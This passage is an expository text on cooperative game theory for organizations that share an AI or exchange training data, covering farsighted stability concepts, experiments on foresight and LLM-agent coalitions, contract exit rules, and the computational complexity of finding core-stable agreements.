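Chwe, in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (1994), assumes that principals are cautious. Given a set K of outcomes, a coalition S's move from x to y is deterred if K contains an outcome z that gives at least one member of S no more than x does, where z is either y itself or an outcome that farsightedly dominates y. K is consistent if it contains exactly the outcomes from which every possible coalition move is deterred. The largest consistent set contains every other consistent set.

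In example 1, the largest consistent set includes the agreement, because A and B's departure leads to (1, 1, 2). In example 2, it contains only (4, 4, 0), since nothing deters A from quitting. The core can therefore exclude outcomes that the largest consistent set includes, and vice versa.

Chwe's set often contains outcomes when the core is empty. Béal, Durieu and Solal (2006), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-games*, prove that it is never empty in games with side payments. But it can include too many outcomes. In the cycle of three pairs from game 2, without the options worth 6, it contains all three pairs' outcomes. B could leave A for C, for example, but C might then leave B for A, and B would get nothing. Under Chwe's definition, that possibility is enough to deter B, however unlikely it is.

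### The farsighted stable set

The farsighted stable set keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's two requirements but uses farsighted dominance. No outcome in the set farsightedly dominates another, and for each outcome outside the set, some outcome in the set farsightedly dominates it. The farsighted stable set gives the same results as Chwe's set in both examples: (3, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 2) in the first, and only (4, 4, 0) in the second.

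Harsanyi's version let a departing coalition dictate what everyone else received. One strange consequence was that, when side payments are possible, it excluded every agreement safely in the core. In *The Farsighted Stable Set*, Ray and Vohra (2013) replace this rule with two conditions. A coalition may take any payoffs it can achieve on its own, and its move does not immediately affect groups from which it takes no members.

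Under these conditions, foresight and the core are closely related. Suppose an agreement gives (3, 3, 3) and no smaller coalition could match this for all its members. Ray and Vohra prove that such an agreement is a farsighted stable set by itself, because a chain leads back to it from every other outcome. For example, if A and B left and got 4 and 2, B would quit the pair, even though this temporarily leaves it with 0. All three would then be alone and would gain by returning to the agreement. The agreement is also in Chwe's set, because nobody gains from a departure that ends with a return to the same payoffs.

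The two examples differ from the core because each breaks one of these conditions. In example 1, C's rival lowers A and B's payoffs, although C takes no members from their group. In example 2, A and B can get 4 each only after A has quit. If they could get 4 each from the start, they would block the agreement, so it would not be in the core.

Agreements on the edge of the core are less secure. Suppose an AI project worth 1 needs A and at least one of B and C, and the three can divide the gains like money. The only division in the core gives everything to A. But B and C could withdraw together, leaving everyone with 0, and A would then accept less than 1. In every farsighted stable set of this game, A gets a fixed amount strictly between 0 and 1.

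A farsighted stable set may also fail to exist. Ray and Vohra show that a cycle of three pairs like the one above has none.

Foresight can also protect voting rules. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) counts a rule as self-maintaining if no coalition prefers to replace it with another. More rules are self-maintaining when voters look ahead. In example 1, this is because the first change would only lead to a second.

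### Maximality and consistent expectations

A farsighted stable set assumes that later movers will gain, but not that they will choose their best move. Suppose that after A quits in example 2, B can either regroup with A for (4, 4, 0) or start a project with C. The second option gives A only 1, and the table considers two possible payoffs for B and C:

| B and C's project | Whom B should choose | Is (3, 3, 3) in the farsighted stable set? | Is it in the largest consistent set? | Should A stay? |
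|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 5) | C | No | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 3, 3) | A | No | Yes | No |

The farsighted stable set is too optimistic in the first row, because it lets A expect B to join A even though B would do better with C. In the second row, the largest consistent set is too pessimistic, because it lets A fear a choice that B has no reason to make.

Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, solve this by giving all principals the same expectation, which specifies the next move from every outcome and who makes it. They require that:

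- no coalition can gain by leaving an outcome where the expectation says that nothing will change,
- every expected chain benefits all the coalitions that carry it out, and
- no coalition that is expected to move has another move that would eventually make all its members better off.

The last requirement is called maximality. The outcomes at which an expectation stops form a rational expectations farsighted stable set. In both original examples, this concept gives the same result as the two earlier ones.

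Basic maximality allows A to expect A and B to regroup even in the first row of the table, because as a pair they have no better move. Under strong maximality, moves by other coalitions also count if they include at least one of the expected movers. B could get 5 by leaving A and joining C, so A must expect that instead. Strong maximality therefore gives the right answer in both rows.

A shared expectation also prevents principals from acting on incompatible expectations. The 2015 version of Dutta and Vohra's paper has an example with two agreements, each worth 1 to everyone. A can end the first and B can end the second, and in either case C then chooses A or B as a partner. C and its partner get 3 each, and the other gets 0. The farsighted stable set excludes the first agreement because A expects C to choose A, and excludes the second because B expects C to choose B. If A and B expect the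 same choice from C, one of the agreements is stable.

Agreements that no smaller coalition can match, like the one in Ray and Vohra's theorem, remain stable under strong maximality. The main weakness is that a suitable expectation may not exist. The cycle of three pairs has none, and strong maximality can rule out every expectation in games where the basic version allows some. When several expectations are possible, the theory does not determine which one the principals will share.

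Vohra and Ray (2018), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, consider an even stronger requirement, under which any coalition may intervene at any point. They let expectations depend on earlier moves and give two conditions under which a farsighted stable set already meets this requirement. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, gives a counterexample to a lemma in the published proof and adds a condition under which the lemma holds. This condition restricts how the remaining members of a group reorganize when others leave.

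### How far people look ahead

All these concepts allow chains of any length, but real principals may look only a few moves ahead. *Limited Farsightedness in Priority-Based Matching* (2022) defines a version in which movers compare the current outcome with the one k moves later, or with the final outcome if the chain ends sooner. In our examples, k = 1 leads to the same choices as the core, and A needs k = 2 to see the benefit of quitting in example 2.

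Looking further ahead does not always make an agreement more stable. Suppose that in example 1, A and B can respond to C's rival by winning back its customers, which gives payoffs of (3.5, 3.5, 0). If A and B look only one move ahead, they leave to get 4. If they look two moves ahead, they foresee the rival and stay. If they look three moves ahead, they realize that C would not launch the rival, because C would end up with 0 instead of 1, so they leave.

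Most laboratory evidence comes from experiments in which people form and cut links in a network. *Limited farsightedness in network formation* (Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues, 2016) found that neither short-sighted nor fully farsighted theories predicted the results well. Networks that were stable under either theory failed to emerge if people with limited foresight would have wanted to change them. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Myopic or Farsighted*, had reported support for farsighted stability and strongly rejected short-sighted behavior. The evidence for full foresight seems to have weakened once the researchers considered limited foresight.

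Other experiments found more short-sighted behavior. *Dynamics and stability of social and economic networks* (Carrillo and Gaduh, 2021) found that most choices in groups of six were rational in the short term, though participants varied in sophistication. In *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games* (Teteryatnikova and Tremewan, 2020), participants were paid continuously while the network changed. Short-sighted theories identified the most stable networks precisely, but farsighted theories, especially pessimistic ones, identified some stable networks that the short-sighted theories missed.

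Continuous payment makes the immediate effects of a move matter more, and the owners of an AI also earn or lose money while a chain of defections unfolds. But the owners have advisers and months to plan, so they may look further ahead than people in a laboratory.

### Coalitions of language-model agents

Principals might also let AI agents negotiate for them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied six agents based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all models from 2024. The agents formed teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, one agent could switch teams or work alone, and an episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 400 episodes for each of six methods and measured how often the result was Nash stable (no single agent wanted to move):

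| Method | Nash-stable results |
|---|---|
| Random teams | 28.3% |
| Asking agents directly | 41.8% |
| Always joining the team with the highest immediate payoff | 52.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% |
| Prompts about skills, payoffs and coordination costs | 73.2% |

These figures are weak evidence about whether the agents found good coalitions. Under the paper's payoff formula, each agent would get at least 0.51 by working alone and less than 0.20 in any pair, and larger teams do even worse. The only stable arrangement is therefore for all six to work alone. But the researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the rates mainly measure how consistently the agents answered. The experiment also didn't test foresight or departures by groups.

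*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lets agents look a limited number of moves ahead, and tests them in groups of 4, 8 and 16. It proves that the result is Nash stable with probability at least 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents, ε is each agent's chance of an error, and η is the chance that the agents miss something important by not looking further. With 16 agents that each have a 5% chance of error, the guaranteed probability is at most 20%.

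*Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates negotiations between Belgian political parties. It traces each clause of the simulated agreement to a party's manifesto and compares the agreement with the real coalition agreement. These checks test whether the terms are realistic, but not whether a party would gain by walking out.

### Exit rules that shape the chain

The formal models specify which coalitions can move from one outcome to another. A contract between the owners of an AI can change which of these moves are possible. The same contract rule can make one agreement more stable and another less stable, as the two examples show.

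A model's weights are the numerical parameters needed to run it. In example 1, C can launch a rival quickly if it keeps a copy of the weights. If A and B take the only copy, C may be unable to respond, so they can leave and keep their 4 each. But giving everyone a copy also makes it easier for a single principal to leave by itself. If C could get more than 3 with its own copy, it would block the agreement.

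In example 2, the contract could leave the weights with B and C, so A's departure would no longer end the shared AI. This deters A only if B then gets at least 4 by staying with C. Otherwise, B would still prefer to join A.

If payoffs are annual, the gain from leaving depends on how long C takes to build its rival. Suppose the principals in example 1 plan for ten years. If A and B leave, each gains 1 per year until C's rival is ready and loses 2 per year afterwards, so they gain overall if C needs more than about 6.7 years. A notice period as long as C's building time would remove that gain, because the rival would be ready when they left.

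In example 2, A loses 1 per year until it regroups with B and gains 1 per year afterwards. A therefore gains overall from quitting if regrouping takes less than five years. A notice period could shorten the time to regroup by letting A and B prepare their new AI in advance, but it would also give C time to make B a better offer.

A right to return to the shared AI weakens the deterrent against leaving it. In example 1, all three would rather return than continue competing. If they can return after a year of competition, A and B lose only 2 each during that year, so they gain by leaving if they have a lead of more than two years.

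In example 2, the contract could give C the right to join any AI that A and B later build, on the original terms. Regrouping would then lead back to (3, 3, 3), and A would have no reason to quit. This works only if someone, such as a court or a third party that holds the weights, can enforce C's right after the shared AI has ended.

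## Organizations that exchange training data, and the difficulty of finding a stable agreement

Organizations that do not want to share one AI can still help each other by exchanging training data. Each trains its own model and decides how much of its data to share, and with whom. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) proves that a stable exchange exists under fairly broad conditions, but that finding one can be extremely hard. Many other games without side payments have the same difficulty.

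### Gains from data and costs of sharing

In their model, xᵢⱼ is the fraction of its data that organization i shares with organization j. Each organization's utility is its gain from the data it receives minus its cost from the data it shares:

uᵢ(x) = pᵢ(data received) − cᵢ(data shared).

Sharing data might weaken privacy or make an organization lose a competitive advantage. As in federated learning, the organizations never hand over the records themselves, so organization j cannot pass organization i's data on to anyone else.

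A coalition that leaves an agreement can exchange data only among its own members. If organizations lost nothing by sharing, they could all share everything, and no smaller group could offer its members more data. If they do lose something, sharing everything may be too much. Suppose a firm gains 6 from half of another firm's data and 8 from all of it, but loses 1 by sharing half of its own data and 4 by sharing all of it. Two such firms get a net gain of 5 each by exchanging half their data, but only 4 by exchanging all of it.

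These invented numbers meet the two conditions of the existence theorem. Gains are concave, because the second half of the data is worth less than the first, and costs are convex, because the second half costs more to share. Song and colleagues argue that both conditions are common. Many models improve more slowly as they get more data, and an organization can start with the records that are least costly to share.

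### Why a stable exchange exists

Under these conditions the game is balanced, so by Scarf's theorem its core is nonempty. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, could each get a payoff of at least 1 by exchanging data with either of the others. All three together can also get at least 1 each by carrying out the three pairs' plans at once, each at half scale. A then shares half as much data with B as it would if only those two exchanged data, and likewise with C.

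Since gains are concave, A's gain is at least the average of its gains in the two pairs. Since costs are convex, its cost is at most the average of its costs in those pairs. A's utility is therefore at least 1, and the same is true of B and C. For any other balanced family, we scale each coalition's plan by that coalition's weight.

This works because each hospital receives its data separately. The plan for A and B uses only the data that pass between them, so it doesn't affect the other two. One shared AI, as we saw, does not have enough effort for all three plans at half scale. A can also share with B but not with C, which is impossible with a single AI or a jointly trained model like CoreFed's.

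The exchanges are no longer separate if the organizations compete. If A's data help B win customers from C, C's payoff depends on the exchange between A and B. Song and colleagues suspect that stable exchanges are unlikely in such markets.

### Data that are useful only in large amounts

Without the two conditions, even three organizations may have no stable exchange. In an example from Song and colleagues, data are useful only if an organization receives nearly all of another's dataset, and no organization can afford to share with more than one partner. This leaves five possible exchanges:

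| Exchange | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| C and A | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A gives to B, B to C, C to A | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| A gives to C, C to B, B to A | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The three pairs form the same cycle as in game 2, with every payoff divided by 8. The two circular exchanges do not help, because each leaves one organization worse off than sharing nothing.

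Suppose instead that half a dataset brought half the gain at half the cost. Each organization could then trade half its data with each partner and get 0.1875, and no full swap between two of them would give both more. (Some pair might still do better by trading unequal amounts, but the theorem says that at least one exchange is stable.)

Song and colleagues also give two examples in which only one condition fails. In the first, the gains are not concave because small amounts of data are useless. In the second, the costs are not convex because most of the cost arises as soon as an organization starts to share, as might happen if every new partner required a legal review.

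### Why Scarf's method can take so long

Scarf's method took only three steps in game 2, but in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the game.

This kind of search problem is like walking through a building in which every room has at most one door in and one door out. We start in a room that has only a door out. We can never return to a room we have visited, so we eventually reach one with no way out. Given any room's number, a computer can quickly work out which rooms come before and after it. But if room numbers have 100 binary digits, there may be about 10³⁰ rooms, too many to walk through.

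The class PPAD contains the problems that we can translate into such a search. Each has a solution, and we can check a proposed one, but nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class, whose name stands for "polynomial parity argument in a directed graph".

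A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is one example. *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems* (Kintali, 2008) proved that finding the weights in Scarf's lemma is another.

Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues (2009), in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems*, extended this result to the core. They assume that the input has three parts:

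- a list of the principals,
- a list of some of the coalitions smaller than the grand coalition, and
- for each coalition on the list, a finite number of payoff combinations that it can secure.

Any other coalition can secure only 0 for each member. The input omits the grand coalition's options because they are exactly the ones that balancedness requires, so every such game has a nonempty core. For game 2, the list would contain only the three pairs, with one payoff combination each, and the grand coalition could attain (1, 1, 1).

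Kintali and colleagues prove that finding a point in the core of such a game is PPAD-complete. Running time is measured against the length of the list of coalitions, so the difficulty does not come from having to read a long list. Even when only a few hundred coalitions matter, the path to a point in the core may be too long to follow.

### How a game can contain a hard calculation

The proof starts with a simpler game about bloggers. Each blogger fills a page with original writing or material copied from other blogs, and ranks the possible sources. Nobody can copy more from a blog than its author wrote.

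Suppose blogger N would rather copy from X than write, and X writes a fraction x of its own page. N copies that much and has to write the remaining 1 − x, just as a "not" gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Other groups of bloggers can add, halve and compare numbers. By combining enough of these groups, Kintali and colleagues can build a game whose stable outcomes solve a problem already known to be PPAD-complete. Further steps turn the bloggers into coalition members in a balanced game.

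Song and colleagues use one of the problems in this chain, a matching problem with groups of three, to prove that finding a stable data exchange is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD. This holds even when gains are concave, costs are convex and only coalitions up to a fixed size can leave.

Side payments make it much easier to find a stable agreement. If we know the value of every coalition that matters, a single linear program finds a point in the core or shows that there is none. One reason is that any mixture of two stable divisions of money is also stable. Without side payments, a mixture of two stable agreements may be unstable, so the stable outcomes can lie in separate regions with unstable ones between them. Suppose A and B can leave an agreement with C and get 2 each. Agreements that give A and B payoffs of 3 and 0, or 0 and 3, can both be stable, but halfway between them A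 and B each get only 1.5, so they would leave together.

### Scarf's method in practice

The worst case may be rare. Song and colleagues tested Scarf's method on simulated agents with routes through New York's street network. Each agent had a few measurements of the delay on every road along its route and could exchange them with agents whose routes overlapped its own. The tests used 3 to 27 agents and considered only coalitions of three.

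The method took 238 steps on average and at most 1,434. With 27 agents, the matrices had about 2,900 columns on average, which makes more than 10⁶⁵ possible sets of 27 columns. The path still took only 38 seconds on average. (The paper describes the growth in the number of steps as linear in one place and as seemingly quadratic in another, but both are far slower than exponential growth.)

Listing what each coalition could achieve took much longer than following the path. For 27 agents, this stage took between 2.5 minutes and 2.7 hours. The time would grow quickly with larger coalitions. With ten payoff levels per member, a coalition of three has up to 1,000 payoff combinations to consider, and a coalition of ten has up to 10 billion.

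The tests also accepted any exchange if no coalition could improve the result by more than 0.1 for every member. This standard is loose for agents with short routes. Total uncertainty on a five-road route starts at only about 0.3 on average, so the agents in a group with such routes could each remove another third of that starting uncertainty without the group counting as a blocking coalition.

### Finding, deciding and checking

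Principals may face three tasks. If the game is balanced, a stable outcome must exist, and they have to find one. If the game is not balanced, they first have to decide whether any stable outcome exists. If someone proposes an outcome, they have to check whether a coalition blocks it.

Two more classes describe these tasks. A question is in NP if a "yes" answer always has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if a "no" answer does. The hardest problems in each class are called complete, and most researchers believe no method can solve every case of them quickly.

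| Task | Type of game | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a stable outcome | Balanced, with listed options | PPAD-complete | Kintali and colleagues |
| Find a stable outcome | Data exchange, concave gains and convex costs | At least as hard as PPAD | Song and colleagues |
| Decide whether one exists | Listed options for smaller coalitions only | NP-complete | Conitzer and Sandholm |
| Decide whether one exists | Listed options for all coalitions | Easy | Conitzer and Sandholm |
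| Decide whether one exists | Data exchange, any gains and costs | At least as hard as NP | Song and colleagues |
| Check a proposed outcome | Listed options | Easy | Conitzer and Sandholm |
| Check a proposed outcome | Data exchange, linear gains and convex costs | co-NP-complete | Song and colleagues |

Conitzer and Sandholm list only the coalitions that achieve something new by working together. Larger groups can combine the options of separate coalitions. To check an outcome, we compare it with each option on the list. Deciding whether a stable outcome exists is harder because we must also work out which combinations the grand coalition can form.

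In their proof, a fourth principal, W, can end the cycle of three pairs by joining all three of its members. The remaining principals can work only in certain groups of three. If one of them is left without a group, W prefers to pair with that principal, and the cycle starts again. A stable outcome therefore exists only if some of these groups cover all the remaining principals without overlapping, and deciding whether they can is a standard NP-complete puzzle. Song and colleagues use the same idea for data exchanges.

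If utility can be transferred only within the grand coalition, deciding whether the core is nonempty stays NP-complete even when the input includes the grand coalition's options. In other games with side payments, there is a short proof when the core is empty rather than when it is nonempty. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) considers games in which a computer can quickly calculate any coalition's value. If the core of such a game is empty, it takes at most as many coalitions as there are players to prove it. Deciding whether the core is nonempty is therefore in co-NP, and the paper shows that it is co-NP-complete for several common ways of describing a game.

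Checking whether an outcome is in the core becomes hard when the input describes the coalitions' options by formulas instead of listing them. This is also true of the public goods games in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, where the check is co-NP-complete. These public goods resemble a shared AI more closely than exchanged data do. In the Chicago bus study, the 77 community areas could form about 1.5 × 10²³ coalitions.

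### What this means for a few principals

These results describe how the work grows as games get larger, so they matter less for small groups. Ten principals can form 1,023 coalitions. If a computer takes one second to check whether a coalition can improve on a proposal, it can check them all in about 17 minutes. Thirty principals can form about 1.07 billion coalitions, and checking them all at the same speed would take about 34 years.

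The principals can often shorten the list of coalitions they need to check. Biró and Fleiner, in *Fractional Solutions for NTU-Games*, show that we can ignore a coalition if, whatever it does, some smaller group within it could do as well for its own members. In their example, six people can form 63 coalitions, but only four joint activities matter: a game of bridge, a game of poker and two games of chess. If thirty principals know that no more than three of them could leave together, they have only 4,525 coalitions to check.

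In some of the earlier cases, the principals can maximize Nash welfare or take turns vetoing options instead of searching through coalitions.

Even ten principals may struggle to estimate what all 1,023 coalitions could achieve. A hospital may not know how good a model it could train with two others until it has tried. For a small consortium, making these estimates is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time.

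### Settling for approximate stability

Principals may be satisfied with an agreement if no coalition could leave it and make every member better off by more than a small amount, ε. If the legal fees, delays and lost goodwill from leaving would make each principal worse off by at least ε, such an agreement is as secure as one in the core. Each principal can have its own ε, measured on its own scale.

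Approximation makes the search easier, but it remains difficult. Kintali and colleagues prove that, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast solution, no method can reach every desired ε in a time that grows only moderately with both the size of the game and 1/ε. This does not rule out a fast method for one fixed, fairly loose ε.

A small tolerance may also fail to create a stable agreement where none exists. In the example with five possible exchanges, some coalition can always give each of its members almost 0.125 more. So no exchange is stable, even if the organizations ignore gains of up to 0.1.

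### Who finds the blocking coalition?

An agreement outside the core breaks down only if someone notices the opportunity to leave. When stability is hard to check, potential defectors face the same search as the principals who designed the agreement. An unstable agreement among thirty organizations could last for years because nobody has found the eight that would do better together.

Principals should not rely too much on the difficulty of the general problem to keep an agreement stable. Proving stability requires ruling out every possible blocking coalition, but defectors need to find only one. Two hospitals that already work together may see at once that they could do better on their own. Better software could also uncover a coalition that nobody noticed when the principals signed the agreement.

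Once someone has found a blocking coalition, its members can usually confirm their gains quickly. The principals could therefore test a draft agreement by inviting anyone to name a coalition and a plan that would make all its members better off. After each successful objection, they would revise the draft and repeat the test. If nobody finds an objection, the agreement may still be unstable, but the principals have some evidence that leaving it would be hard to organize. A long series of successful objections is harder to interpret, because the core could be empty or the principals could have not reached it yet.
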